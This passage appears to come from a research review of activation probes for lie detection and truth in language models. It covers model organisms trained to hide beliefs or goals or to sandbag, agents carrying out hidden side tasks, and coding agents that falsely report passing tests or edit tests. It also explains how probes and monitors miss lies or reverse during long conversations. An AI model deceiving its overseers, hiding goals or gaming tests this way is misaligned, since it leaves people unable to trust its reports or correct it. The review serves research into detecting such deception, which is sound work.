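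Levinstein and Herrmann's deeper objection applies even to a probe with perfect scores. Researchers can only label sentences whose truth they are sure of, which excludes claims such as "We are morally responsible for our choices." Among the sentences that remain, "true" coincides almost exactly with "true and commonly believed" or "true and easy to check online". The probe could have learned any of these, and they come apart just where researchers would most like to use it, on questions that they can't answer themselves. Removing the labels doesn't help, because "true and commonly believed" also passes CCS's consistency test. For any property $P$,

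$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1$$

They add that even an accurate probe might not measure the model's own beliefs. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices well by reversing his uncle's predictions, but those forecasts are not what his uncle believes.

Later work answers part of this criticism. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues conclude that the failures came from the older models' inconsistent representation of truth, not from the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than chance would pass.

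The choice of layer also affects how well probes handle negation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts got negated facts almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. Bao and colleagues also used early-middle or middle layers, while Levinstein and Herrmann probed only layers near the end of the network. Some of the original failure may therefore have come from probing the wrong layers.

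A probe that handles negation well could still be tracking what is commonly believed rather than what is true. Recent results on truth probes are also mixed. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models and found that common methods gave no reliable direction for truth that transferred between settings. They also found a third signal, for statements that are neither true nor false. A probe with only two classes must label such statements as one or the other.

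Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, responded to their own criticism by proposing that a belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model. Each requirement is a matter of degree. Coherence is especially useful when labels are scarce, because researchers can check whether a probe gives compatible answers to a claim and its negation without knowing which is true.

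Liars' Bench gets closer to the individual model's beliefs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) takes labels from the benchmark and describes a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. These labels can still be wrong. One part of the benchmark uses questions about hazardous subjects and relies on an existing answer key, and if the key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer can be labelled as lying. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, and it flagged 20% of the listed answers as incorrect and a further 10% of the questions as having several correct answers or none. It disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34% of the examples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled as honest.

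Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set out the most careful version of this approach so far. They accept that a model believes a statement if any one of three conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool.
- The model asserts the statement once the researchers remove a pressure or incentive to deny it.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning that the statement is true.

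The first condition gives the safest labels, because anyone can check them by reading the transcript. If a coding agent reports that a failed test passed, the report is false whatever the agent's motives. One objection to the second condition is that pressure may change a model's belief. The third doesn't fully exclude a reflex, since a model might do well in training by memorising responses.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes mainly on the first kind of label. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, and they estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on another model's judgments under a similar definition. Most of the examples are artificial, made by taking an existing conversation and adding a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply.

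### Written reasoning and implanted beliefs

Smith and colleagues agree that the label is usually clear if a model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive the user. But a model can deceive without writing the plan down, and labels based on written reasoning would count all such cases as honest. A probe trained and tested on these labels might detect only written plans, which a monitor could find by reading the text. In 2025, Smith and colleagues said that models were much less capable without written reasoning, but by October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues were reporting that models could do more and more without it.

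Researchers can instead train a belief or a secret goal into a model and then test whether a probe detects the model denying it. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals biologists breed for experiments. One method fine-tunes the model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), this worked better when the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim directly, while the realism of the documents and the credibility of their sources mattered much less. But models often fail to adopt implausible claims, as Smith and colleagues point out, so researchers still have to check what the model believes.

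A model can change what it says with little change in what it seems to represent as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 answers in the voice of each of 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. The model then identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time. The researchers also scored statements with a truth probe, scaled so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Scores for false claims that the character would have believed, such as that light travels through an ether, rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended these claims 14.2% of the time. A more intensive method of character training raised the probe score by 0.124 and the defence rate to 62.3%.

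The behavioural test is important here because researchers disagree about what a truth probe measures. Together, the two measures suggest that playing a historical figure usually does not change a model's factual beliefs. This is compatible with the Qwen case, since a model probably has less evidence about its own name than about physics.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The creators of one group, trained to underperform on tests, had said that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". Asking the models doesn't settle what they believe, because ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the base for many of these organisms, answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective.

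Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms of their own and kept only examples in which the hidden belief appeared in the written reasoning. One organism believed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, it used the feminine form of the verb. The researchers had not trained it on such questions, so the translation is evidence that the belief was more than a memorised reply. In the organisms of this kind built on the newer of two models, the hidden belief showed up in answers to 78% of such new questions.

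The table compares detectors on ordinary prompted lies and on these organisms. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.5. The first two detectors are activation probes, and the third uses only the probabilities of the model's answers to unrelated questions.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, organisms |
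|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Part of the fall comes from the alarm threshold, which the researchers set using ordinary conversations. An AUROC of 0.75 means both probes still ranked lies above honest replies much of the time. The first probe also scored only 0.5 when the researchers used a prompt to produce the secret about gender, so its failure on that secret wasn't specific to trained lies. The second probe scored 0.85 in the same test, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline.

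A language model that judged the written reasoning did best on the organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. They describe the problem as circular, since showing that an organism is lying requires showing that it believes otherwise, which is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies that some method can detect.

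Hollinsworth and colleagues have since obtained much better results in the same kind of test. They took two model organisms that both denied having a particular hidden goal, though only one of them had it and was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so the text didn't show which denials were lies. Their largest probe, a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens, separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials, a balanced accuracy of about 0.955.

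When a probe fails on an organism, either the probe is bad or the organism never had the belief. Here the probe worked, so neither explanation applies. It had learned mostly from lies that contradicted something in the conversation, so it's hard to see why it would work if the organism had only memorised its denial. The result weakens the claim that probes can't read hidden beliefs, but it doesn't show that they would work on a goal no researcher had trained into a model, because nobody has a labelled example of one in a highly capable model.

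### Deception in real use

Agents that use tools offer better evidence than chat models because they act as well as talk. If an agent deletes a file and then denies it, its actions contradict its words. Smith and colleagues are optimistic about studying such behaviour outside constructed tests, but warn that it has more possible explanations and may be even harder to label. An agent that edits a test to make its code pass may have learned a habit during training, with no intent to deceive.

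A compromise is to build games in which the researchers know all the facts. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses five, including a bluffing game, a maze in which the model gives directions, and negotiations over a car. No prompt asks for deception, but deceiving the other player is useful. A program labels the model's statements by comparing them with the true state of the game, much as in Sokoban, so no person has to judge whether a statement was deceptive. The labels don't show whether the model was thinking about the other player's beliefs, and a model might treat selling a car in a game as another role.

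A probe that scores well on agent transcripts can also have practical weaknesses. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting falsification by Gemini agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false alarm rate on neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a 1% rate. The probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the transcripts, so it can't have read Gemini's beliefs. It may still be useful for finding suspicious transcripts.

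Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on agents given an ordinary task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden second task. A language model labelled the steps that served the hidden task. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probes' AUROC was 0.987 on one set of environments and 0.980 on another, slightly above the best monitors that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976). These labels are fairly reliable because they concern what the agent did and the researchers wrote the hidden instructions. But because the hidden tasks came from the researchers, the tests can't show how well the probes would detect an agent that came up with its own plan.

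### Properties that are easy to label

Many useful properties raise none of these problems. People can usually agree on whether a request is about explosives or cookery. Ambiguous requests will cause some disagreement, but researchers can measure how often it occurs and collect more examples. A researcher can label a program's state by running the program and recording the value of each variable after every line. Grammar and board positions are just as easy to label.

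Some safety problems do not require a label for intent. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery from a model's behaviour and train against it, whether or not the model means to mislead anyone. The same is true of many false reports by coding agents, because a reader can check them against the tool outputs. Labels are hardest to obtain for a model that hides a goal it acquired by itself and leaves no evidence in its text or actions.

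## Whether a probed direction keeps its meaning during a conversation

Even a probe trained on correct labels can become inaccurate if the direction it learned comes to mean something else. A language model's activations change with every message, so this could happen during a single conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a direction that separates true answers from false ones at the start of a conversation still does so at the end. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it often ranked false answers above true ones.

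### Scoring true and false answers

Most of the experiments use the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions about general facts, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and then rewrite each one to reverse the correct answer. This balanced the set, so a probe couldn't do well just by favouring "no".

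The researchers ran Gemma on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the residual stream at the answer token. They then trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. Because they supplied both answers, they could also see how Gemma represents an answer it would never give.

To follow the probe through a conversation, they used a margin:

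$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's logit, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the non-factual one. A positive margin means that the probe scores factual answers higher overall. In this invented example, a conversation affects one question much more than the other:

| | Factual answer | Non-factual answer | Difference |
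|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before | 2.0 | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Question 2, before | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Question 1, after | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Question 2, after | −2.5 | 1.0 | −3.5 |

The margin falls from 5 to −1, even though the probe still ranks the answers to question 1 correctly. A single total can hide such differences between questions, so Lampinen and colleagues calculated separate margins for general facts and for questions about the conversation's topic.

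The margin also stays the same when a conversation shifts the scores of both answers equally. If a conversation lowered all four original scores by 3, the margin would still be 5, but an alarm triggered by scores below zero would go off for every answer. One of the conversations lowered scores in general and also reversed some of them.

### From opposite day to chakras

In the simplest experiment, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks the model for the opposite of each real answer. The model agrees, and two example questions with wrong answers follow. The announcement alone made the probe much worse at separating factual from non-factual answers, and after the examples the probe ranked non-factual answers above factual ones. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way.

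On ordinary short prompts, the factual answer is also the one Gemma is supposed to give, so the probe could have learned either property. The result therefore doesn't mean that Gemma lost track of the facts. To separate the two properties, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, with the factual answers still labelled as factual. The refitted probe had to use a direction that worked whether or not the model was supposed to tell the truth.

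They then replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation about a chatbot's consciousness. In the other, a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Throughout both conversations, the refitted probe's margin stayed roughly the same for general facts, but it became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The table shows how often Gemma itself favoured the correct answer.

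| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Gemma's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Some labels for the consciousness questions are debatable because "no" is marked as the factual answer to whether Gemma experiences qualia (subjective experiences). The chakras conversation was meant to provide clearer cases.

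The reversal was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. It also appeared in nearly every layer where the probe reliably read general facts, so choosing another layer wouldn't prevent it, although doing so did prevent the reversal for negated statements in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*.

In another test, where two copies of a language model argued about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding a message in which the model criticises its earlier replies moved the topic margin back towards the correct answers, but not above zero. Unexpectedly, the same message lowered the margin for general facts, though Gemma still answered 94.8% of the general questions correctly.

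Stories had much less effect. Gemma's representations hardly changed after it appeared to write a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model named Gemma.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker reversal, and the 4-billion one showed little change. Larger models may be harder to probe in this respect, but the evidence comes from three sizes of one model, and the smallest may have followed the conversations less well. Qwen3 14B, from another developer, also reversed on opposite day. It got only 52.2% of the consciousness questions right without any conversation, so the researchers couldn't use it for the later tests.

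### A changed belief, a role or the wrong concept

Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that Gemma's representations adapt to the role it is playing. Alternatively, the conversation may have changed what Gemma believes, however belief is defined, or the probe may never have measured factuality.

The argument between two copies is the best evidence against a change of belief, because a view that reverses whenever the speaker changes hardly counts as a belief. The other evidence is weaker. Lampinen and colleagues think the similar results for replayed and self-written conversations fit role-play, but a text could change Gemma's beliefs regardless of who wrote it. The weak effect of stories is also inconclusive, because people don't usually believe the novels they read.

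The probe could have measured the wrong thing. For example, suppose one activation is 1 for a true answer and −1 for a false one, and a second is 2 for the answer the current speaker would give and −2 for the other answer. On short prompts, the speaker gives true answers, so a probe with weights (1, 2) scores true answers at 5 and false ones at −5. If the speaker would give the false answer, the true answer has activations (1, −2) and scores −3, while the false answer scores 3. The probe now scores the false answer higher, even though the first activation still distinguishes true answers from false ones perfectly.

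Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced this situation deliberately. A prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model earns a reward for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the rewarded answer, because the two always match. On conversations with rivals, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the value from the prompt, but the result still shows that a probe can reverse while the information remains intact.

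Lampinen and colleagues had tried a similar remedy by training on opposite-day examples, but their refitted probe still reversed in the later conversations. Perhaps this is because someone playing opposite day knows the real answers and gives wrong ones, while the self-declared god in the chakras conversation is written as sincere. A probe that tracks what the current speaker believes would work on opposite day, reverse in the chakras conversation, switch sides during the argument and barely change during a story. If the refitted probe measures this, the role-play explanation and the wrong-concept explanation are both correct.

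A better test would be to train a probe on many conversations in which a speaker sincerely asserts falsehoods, then apply it to conversations on new topics. If it ranked the answers correctly, the model must still represent the truth separately from the role. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one unusual kind of lying scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, but a probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. However, this result doesn't show whether the second probe would work on a kind it wasn't trained on.

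If no such probe could be found, researchers would still need to determine whether the model had changed its belief or only its role. They could test this by asking the model to drop the role, challenging its claims and checking whether it relies on them in unrelated tasks. Sturgeon and colleagues tried some of these tests with their historical characters. The probe's score for a claim helped to predict whether the model would defend that claim when challenged. The model defended claims scoring one standard deviation below average about 7% of the time, and those scoring one above about 27% of the time.

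Sturgeon and colleagues' truth probe also changed much less under role-play than Lampinen and colleagues' did. When prompted to be a historical figure, Llama 3.3 70B adopted that identity every time. The probe's scores for false claims the figure would have believed rose slightly relative to other false claims about the same subjects, but did not reach the range of true statements. Several differences between the studies could explain the smaller change. Sturgeon and colleagues used a different model, and a single prompt rather than a long conversation in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. They also put each claim in the user's message, although scoring it as the assistant's message made little difference. Role-play therefore doesn't always reverse a truth probe's scores, and nobody has isolated which feature of a conversation causes the reversal.

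### How a probe can pass its tests and then mislead

A test made of short prompts can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what the assistant should say or what the current speaker believes. These properties no longer coincide in conversations where a model has been talked into a strange position, and a safety monitor should catch such conversations.

A developer might try to guard against this by checking the probe on known facts during each conversation. In both replayed conversations, the probe would have passed, because it still classified general facts correctly. Yet after the chakras conversation, an alarm for false statements could have missed the model's claim to be a god and gone off at its statement that it was a language model. Truth probes trained without labels by Contrast-Consistent Search also failed, often scoring below chance on topic questions after a conversation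 and sometimes on general facts too.

Interventions can also become unreliable. The researchers found that pushing Gemma's activations along one direction made it more likely to answer "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "yes" less likely. After the consciousness conversation, it had roughly the expected effect, so an intervention that works in one long conversation may not work in another.

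Geometry helps to distinguish a weakened probe from a reversed one. Let $v = h^+ - h^-$ be the difference between the activations for the factual and non-factual answers. The probe's bias cancels out, so a question contributes

$$w \cdot v = \|w\|\,\|v\| \cos\theta$$

to the margin, where $\theta$ is the angle between the probe's weights $w$ and $v$. If the conversation turns $v$ to 60 degrees from $w$, the contribution is half what it would be if they were aligned. It becomes negative only beyond 90 degrees.

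Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each claim, they measured the angle between $v$ with a relevant passage in the prompt and $v$ without one. The two were almost perpendicular in the early layers and closer in the middle layers, but never matched. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned $v$ further than passages that agreed with it. So ordinary documents can turn a truth direction too, although in the middle layers they turned it much less, on average, than a reversal would.

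A probe can also fail without any role-play. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies how a model decides whether to join a group conversation. Probes trained on three-line versions of the conversations performed near chance on the full versions, even though the model's decision after reasoning was also readable from the full versions. Formatting can also matter. When Sturgeon and colleagues moved plain statements into a chat format, their truth probe fell to chance in some middle layers of Llama but still reached an AUROC of 0.92 in a later one. Very long inputs cause further problems, which matter most for deployed probes.

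### Drift in small agents

The same problem can arise in small agents, because their memory also changes throughout an episode. The Sokoban agent keeps near-term and later pushes for the same square in separate channels. Taufeeque and colleagues found that once the earlier push is done, the later one usually moves from a long-term channel to a short-term one. A probe trained only on early steps could rely on the long-term channel and miss the planned push after it moved. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by training their probes on every step of an episode.

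The Othello network is an even closer parallel to the two-sided argument. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents discs as "mine" or "the opponent's". A probe trained only on black's turns to detect black discs would therefore learn the direction for "mine", and on white's turns it would classify every white disc as black. The researchers could discover how the network represents discs because they could compute the correct board after each move from the rules of Othello.

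Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, trained a simulated drone to avoid other aircraft using incomplete information. When a supervisor temporarily took over the steering, the drone's memory kept updating on flight paths it hadn't chosen. Afterwards, facts about the task were harder to decode from its memory, and it was more likely to crash. Giving the network information about the interruptions preserved more of these facts, and the best such design reduced crashes after an interruption by 74%.

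If every step of an episode is labeled, researchers can train a probe on one part and test it on another. If the old probe fails but a newly trained one succeeds, the information is still there, perhaps in a different direction. If both fail, the information may be gone. But refitting can also make a direction seem to drift. Jayabahu refitted a truth probe for each of 14 system prompts on the same model. The refitted probes' AUROC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single unchanged probe never fell below 0.875.

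A lower score may also mean that the input has become less informative. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing a probe's $R^2$ with a floor, the best score possible from simple inputs alone, and a ceiling, the best score possible from the full input:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

In a small transformer that combined the results of simulated studies, a probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the range between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the representation hadn't become less informative. A lower ceiling can't explain Gemma's reversals, because missing information would move a margin towards zero but wouldn't make it negative.

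As in Sokoban, a probe scored against labels from the environment can be marked wrong even when it has read the agent correctly. This can happen if an interrupted drone represents another aircraft in the wrong place.

### Probes that follow a changing representation

Researchers can also measure drift in language models on tasks with known answers. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B a long list of random numbers whose average switched from 300 to 700 after the first thousand. The model's predictions quickly moved to the new average, but their spread took about 300 more tokens to settle.

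The activations for different averages lay along a curve, so the direction of increase changed along it. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 therefore became less accurate on pairs further along. The researchers instead used a separate weight vector for each value, a method called linear field probing. These probes identified the average with up to 99% accuracy, and the researchers could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. Doing the same for truth in a conversation would be much harder, because nobody knows what quantity to use in place of the average.

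A simpler method is to train on examples from every stage of a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) first trained a separate probe for agreement at each turn and found that the directions became more alike as discussions went on. It then used a single direction fitted to all the turns. But for one model, there were fewer than five labeled examples of disagreement after the fourth turn, too few to train a separate probe.

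The same difficulty affects sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features without using labels. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that these networks are built on the false assumption that concepts behave independently and in the same way throughout a text. Their alternative splits each activation into a part predictable from the earlier context and a new part. This might help separate the lasting effect of a role from the content of the latest message, but a researcher would still need labelled conversations to find out which part, if either, tracks the truth.

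## Whether language models use what probes read

A probe can read a concept accurately throughout a conversation even if the model never uses the information. Bush and colleagues edited the activations their probes had read in a Sokoban agent, and the agent changed its route. Researchers have tried similar edits on language models, and the results range from complete failure to large improvements.

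### Swapping activations between two grids

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrite the activations at one place, such as one layer, with the saved ones. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the activations at that place carry information about the landmark that affects the answer. Researchers repeat this for each place they want to test.

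Arghal and colleagues patched GPT-OSS-20B, the model whose maps they had probed, using pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. The grids in each pair had different best moves, and the model had chosen a best move on both. They patched the whole grid, only the squares that differed, or the formatting tokens before or after the model's reasoning, which the probes had read. At each place, they patched layer 7, 15 or 23 alone, and then all layers together.

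Single-layer patches never changed the model's move in 456 runs. The runs covered 24 combinations of place, layer and direction of copying, with 19 runs each if the researchers divided them evenly. Patching all layers did change the move, but the paper's main text and appendix differ on where. According to the main text, these patches worked only at the grid tokens and the token just before the action, and not at the formatting tokens before the reasoning, where the probes had read the map. According to the appendix, all-layer patches always worked.

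The successful patches are weak evidence about where the model stores the grid, because both would almost certainly have worked wherever it was stored. Information about the grid reaches later tokens only through the activations at the grid tokens, so replacing all of those in every layer is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. The other patch replaced the last layer's activations at the token just before the action, which directly determine the output.

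Arghal and colleagues conclude from the failures that the information is spread across layers. In a toy example, three layers each hold a copy of the goal's direction, with +1 for up and −1 for right, and the model moves up if the copies add up to more than zero. If all three copies start at +1, replacing one with −1 lowers the sum from 3 to 1, so the model still moves up. Replacing all three lowers it to −3, and the model moves right. Replacing one copy had an effect, but a test that records only the chosen move misses it. Jenner and colleagues avoided this problem in chess by measuring the log odds of the move.

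Copies in other layers explain the failures at layers 15 and 23 better than they explain the failures at layer 7. After researchers replace the whole grid at layer 7, every later layer at those tokens starts from the new values. The model could then keep its original move only if later tokens had received enough information about the old grid in the first seven layers, which is possible but surprising.

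### Two steering studies with opposite results

Researchers can also steer a model, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, by adding a chosen direction to its activations. This doesn't require copying activations from a second run. The direction is often the average activation for one class minus the average for another. Ideally, researchers compare the result with that of adding a random vector of the same length.

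Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, steered seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. The models answered 500 trivia questions, and linear probes predicted whether each answer would be wrong. The researchers then added the direction separating wrong answers from right ones to the activations at the last token of the prompt, in the layer where the probe worked best. They tried six strengths, three positive and three negative. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

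Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, got the opposite result on a simpler task. Their prompt pairs each of eight entities with a one-word task, such as "baker" with "sweep", then adds distracting tokens and asks for one entity's task. The pairs are random on every trial, so the model can't know the answer from training.

When a model answered incorrectly, a linear probe still identified the right task 32.1% of the time across the 14 models that made enough errors to measure, compared with 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight listed tasks at random. When the researchers changed only the entity in the question, the probe identified the new entity's task about half the time, averaged over all 16 models. A probe that only detected which tasks were in the list would have been right 12.5% of the time.

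To repair errors, they used six pairs and more distracting text. If the probe's answer $\hat{c}$ differed from the model's answer $e$, they changed the activations to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat{c}} - \mu_e\|}$$

Here $\mu_{\hat{c}}$ and $\mu_e$ are the average training activations for the two tasks, and the strength $\alpha$ was 0.5. If the probe and the model agreed, nothing changed. Accuracy rose on all eight models, by an average of 16.8 points. The last three columns give the share of wrong answers that each kind of steering corrected.

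| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Probe's answer as target | Random direction | Correct answer as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 8% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 7% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 3% | 96% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 4% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 5% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 6% | 54% |
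| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 18% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 2% | 18% |

Steering also made some correct answers wrong, because the probe is sometimes wrong when the model is right. For Pythia-1.4B, 93% of the correct answers stayed correct, so the accuracy after steering is about 0.323 × 0.93 + 0.677 × 0.67 = 0.75. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, only 64% stayed correct.

### What differed between them

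| | Roy and colleagues | Ravulapalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Trivia, answered from training | Pairs listed in the prompt |
| What the probe predicts | Whether the answer will be wrong | Which answer is right |
| Direction | One per model | One for each pair of answers |
| Layer | Best for detecting wrong answers | Best for recovering the right answer when the model is wrong |
| Largest strength | 3 standard deviations | 0.5 times the activation vector's length in the main test, and up to 2 times in others |
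| Controls | None with random directions | Random directions and the correct answer as target |

The direction probably matters most, because a direction for "this answer will be wrong" doesn't contain the right answer. If a model never learned who won a race, moving its activations towards those that precede correct answers can't supply the winner's name. Roy and colleagues didn't check whether the models had learned the correct answers to the questions they got wrong. The models might also use the probed signal for something else, such as controlling when they express doubt, and a test that counts only corrected answers would miss that.

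The edits may also have differed greatly in size. If a model's activations had 3,584 dimensions, like Qwen2.5-7B's, and varied equally in all of them, an edit of three standard deviations along one direction would be about $3/\sqrt{3584}$, or 5%, of the vector's typical length. The main repair experiment used edits of 50%. The comparison is rough because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

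A correction rate of exactly zero is also strange, because Roy and colleagues repeated the test with random sampling of the model's words, which should correct a few wrong answers by chance. They don't report how often steering changed an answer at all, so it may have been too weak to have much effect.

The positive result has a different weakness. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed each model towards the answer that the probe had chosen, and a strong enough push will make a model give almost any answer. The random control shows that the direction matters, but not that the model normally uses the information the probe reads. Printing the probe's answer instead of the model's might have been about as accurate. The experiment does show that models sometimes give a wrong answer when the right one is available in their activations, and that an edit can use that information to correct the output.

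The studies agree on error detection more than their titles suggest. Roy and colleagues compared their probes with the model's confidence, based on the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer. For the five models with at least 410 million parameters, confidence had an AUROC between 0.711 and 0.761, and the probes had one between 0.660 and 0.726. The largest gap in the paper's results table is 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, but the abstract gives 0.157. An advantage of the probes is that they can run before the model writes anything.

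Ravulapalli and colleagues also found that a probe's confidence was essentially no better than the model's, with a gain of only 0.003 AUROC across 16 models. A score based on whether the probe and the model agreed did better, raising AUROC by 0.079 over the model's confidence. For example, if the probe is 90% confident in "sweep", the score is 0.9 when the model answers "sweep" and −0.9 when it answers "paint".

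On six models, a probe that the researchers trained once and then froze kept a mean advantage of 0.100 when they changed the test's words, the distracting text or the amount of that text. When they combined two of these changes, the advantage disappeared on one model. The agreement score also requires a probe that can identify the answer, which is much easier with 25 possible tasks than with trivia. Even with 25 tasks, the score's lead over a simple measure of the spread of the model's output probabilities was only 0.025, which is within the margin of error.

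### A clinical test between the two

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct a model's errors in a more realistic task. Qwen2.5-7B read 400 patient cases and flagged 65 of the 144 that doctors had classified as hazardous. Linear probes separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers steered the model along the average difference in activations between hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed. At a strength of 1, this corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 5 of the 65 it had caught, while steering in a random direction corrected 7 and made it miss 7. At a strength of 10, steering along the average difference corrected 19 and made the model miss 4.

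Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they calculated it by subtracting the share of hazards the model flagged from an AUROC, which measures something different. Scoring the model's text less crudely also raised that share from 45% to 73%.

The probe may also have relied on differences between invented cases and real messages. One doctor wrote half of the cases, including 132 of the hazardous ones, and the other half were real patient messages, of which only 12 were hazardous. A classifier that could only tell invented cases from real messages would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe did much better than that, but its score still overstates how well the model recognises hazards. Here, steering the model strongly along a single shared direction helped somewhat, possibly because the model only had to raise an alarm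 rather than recall a particular name.

### Directions that don't drive the answer

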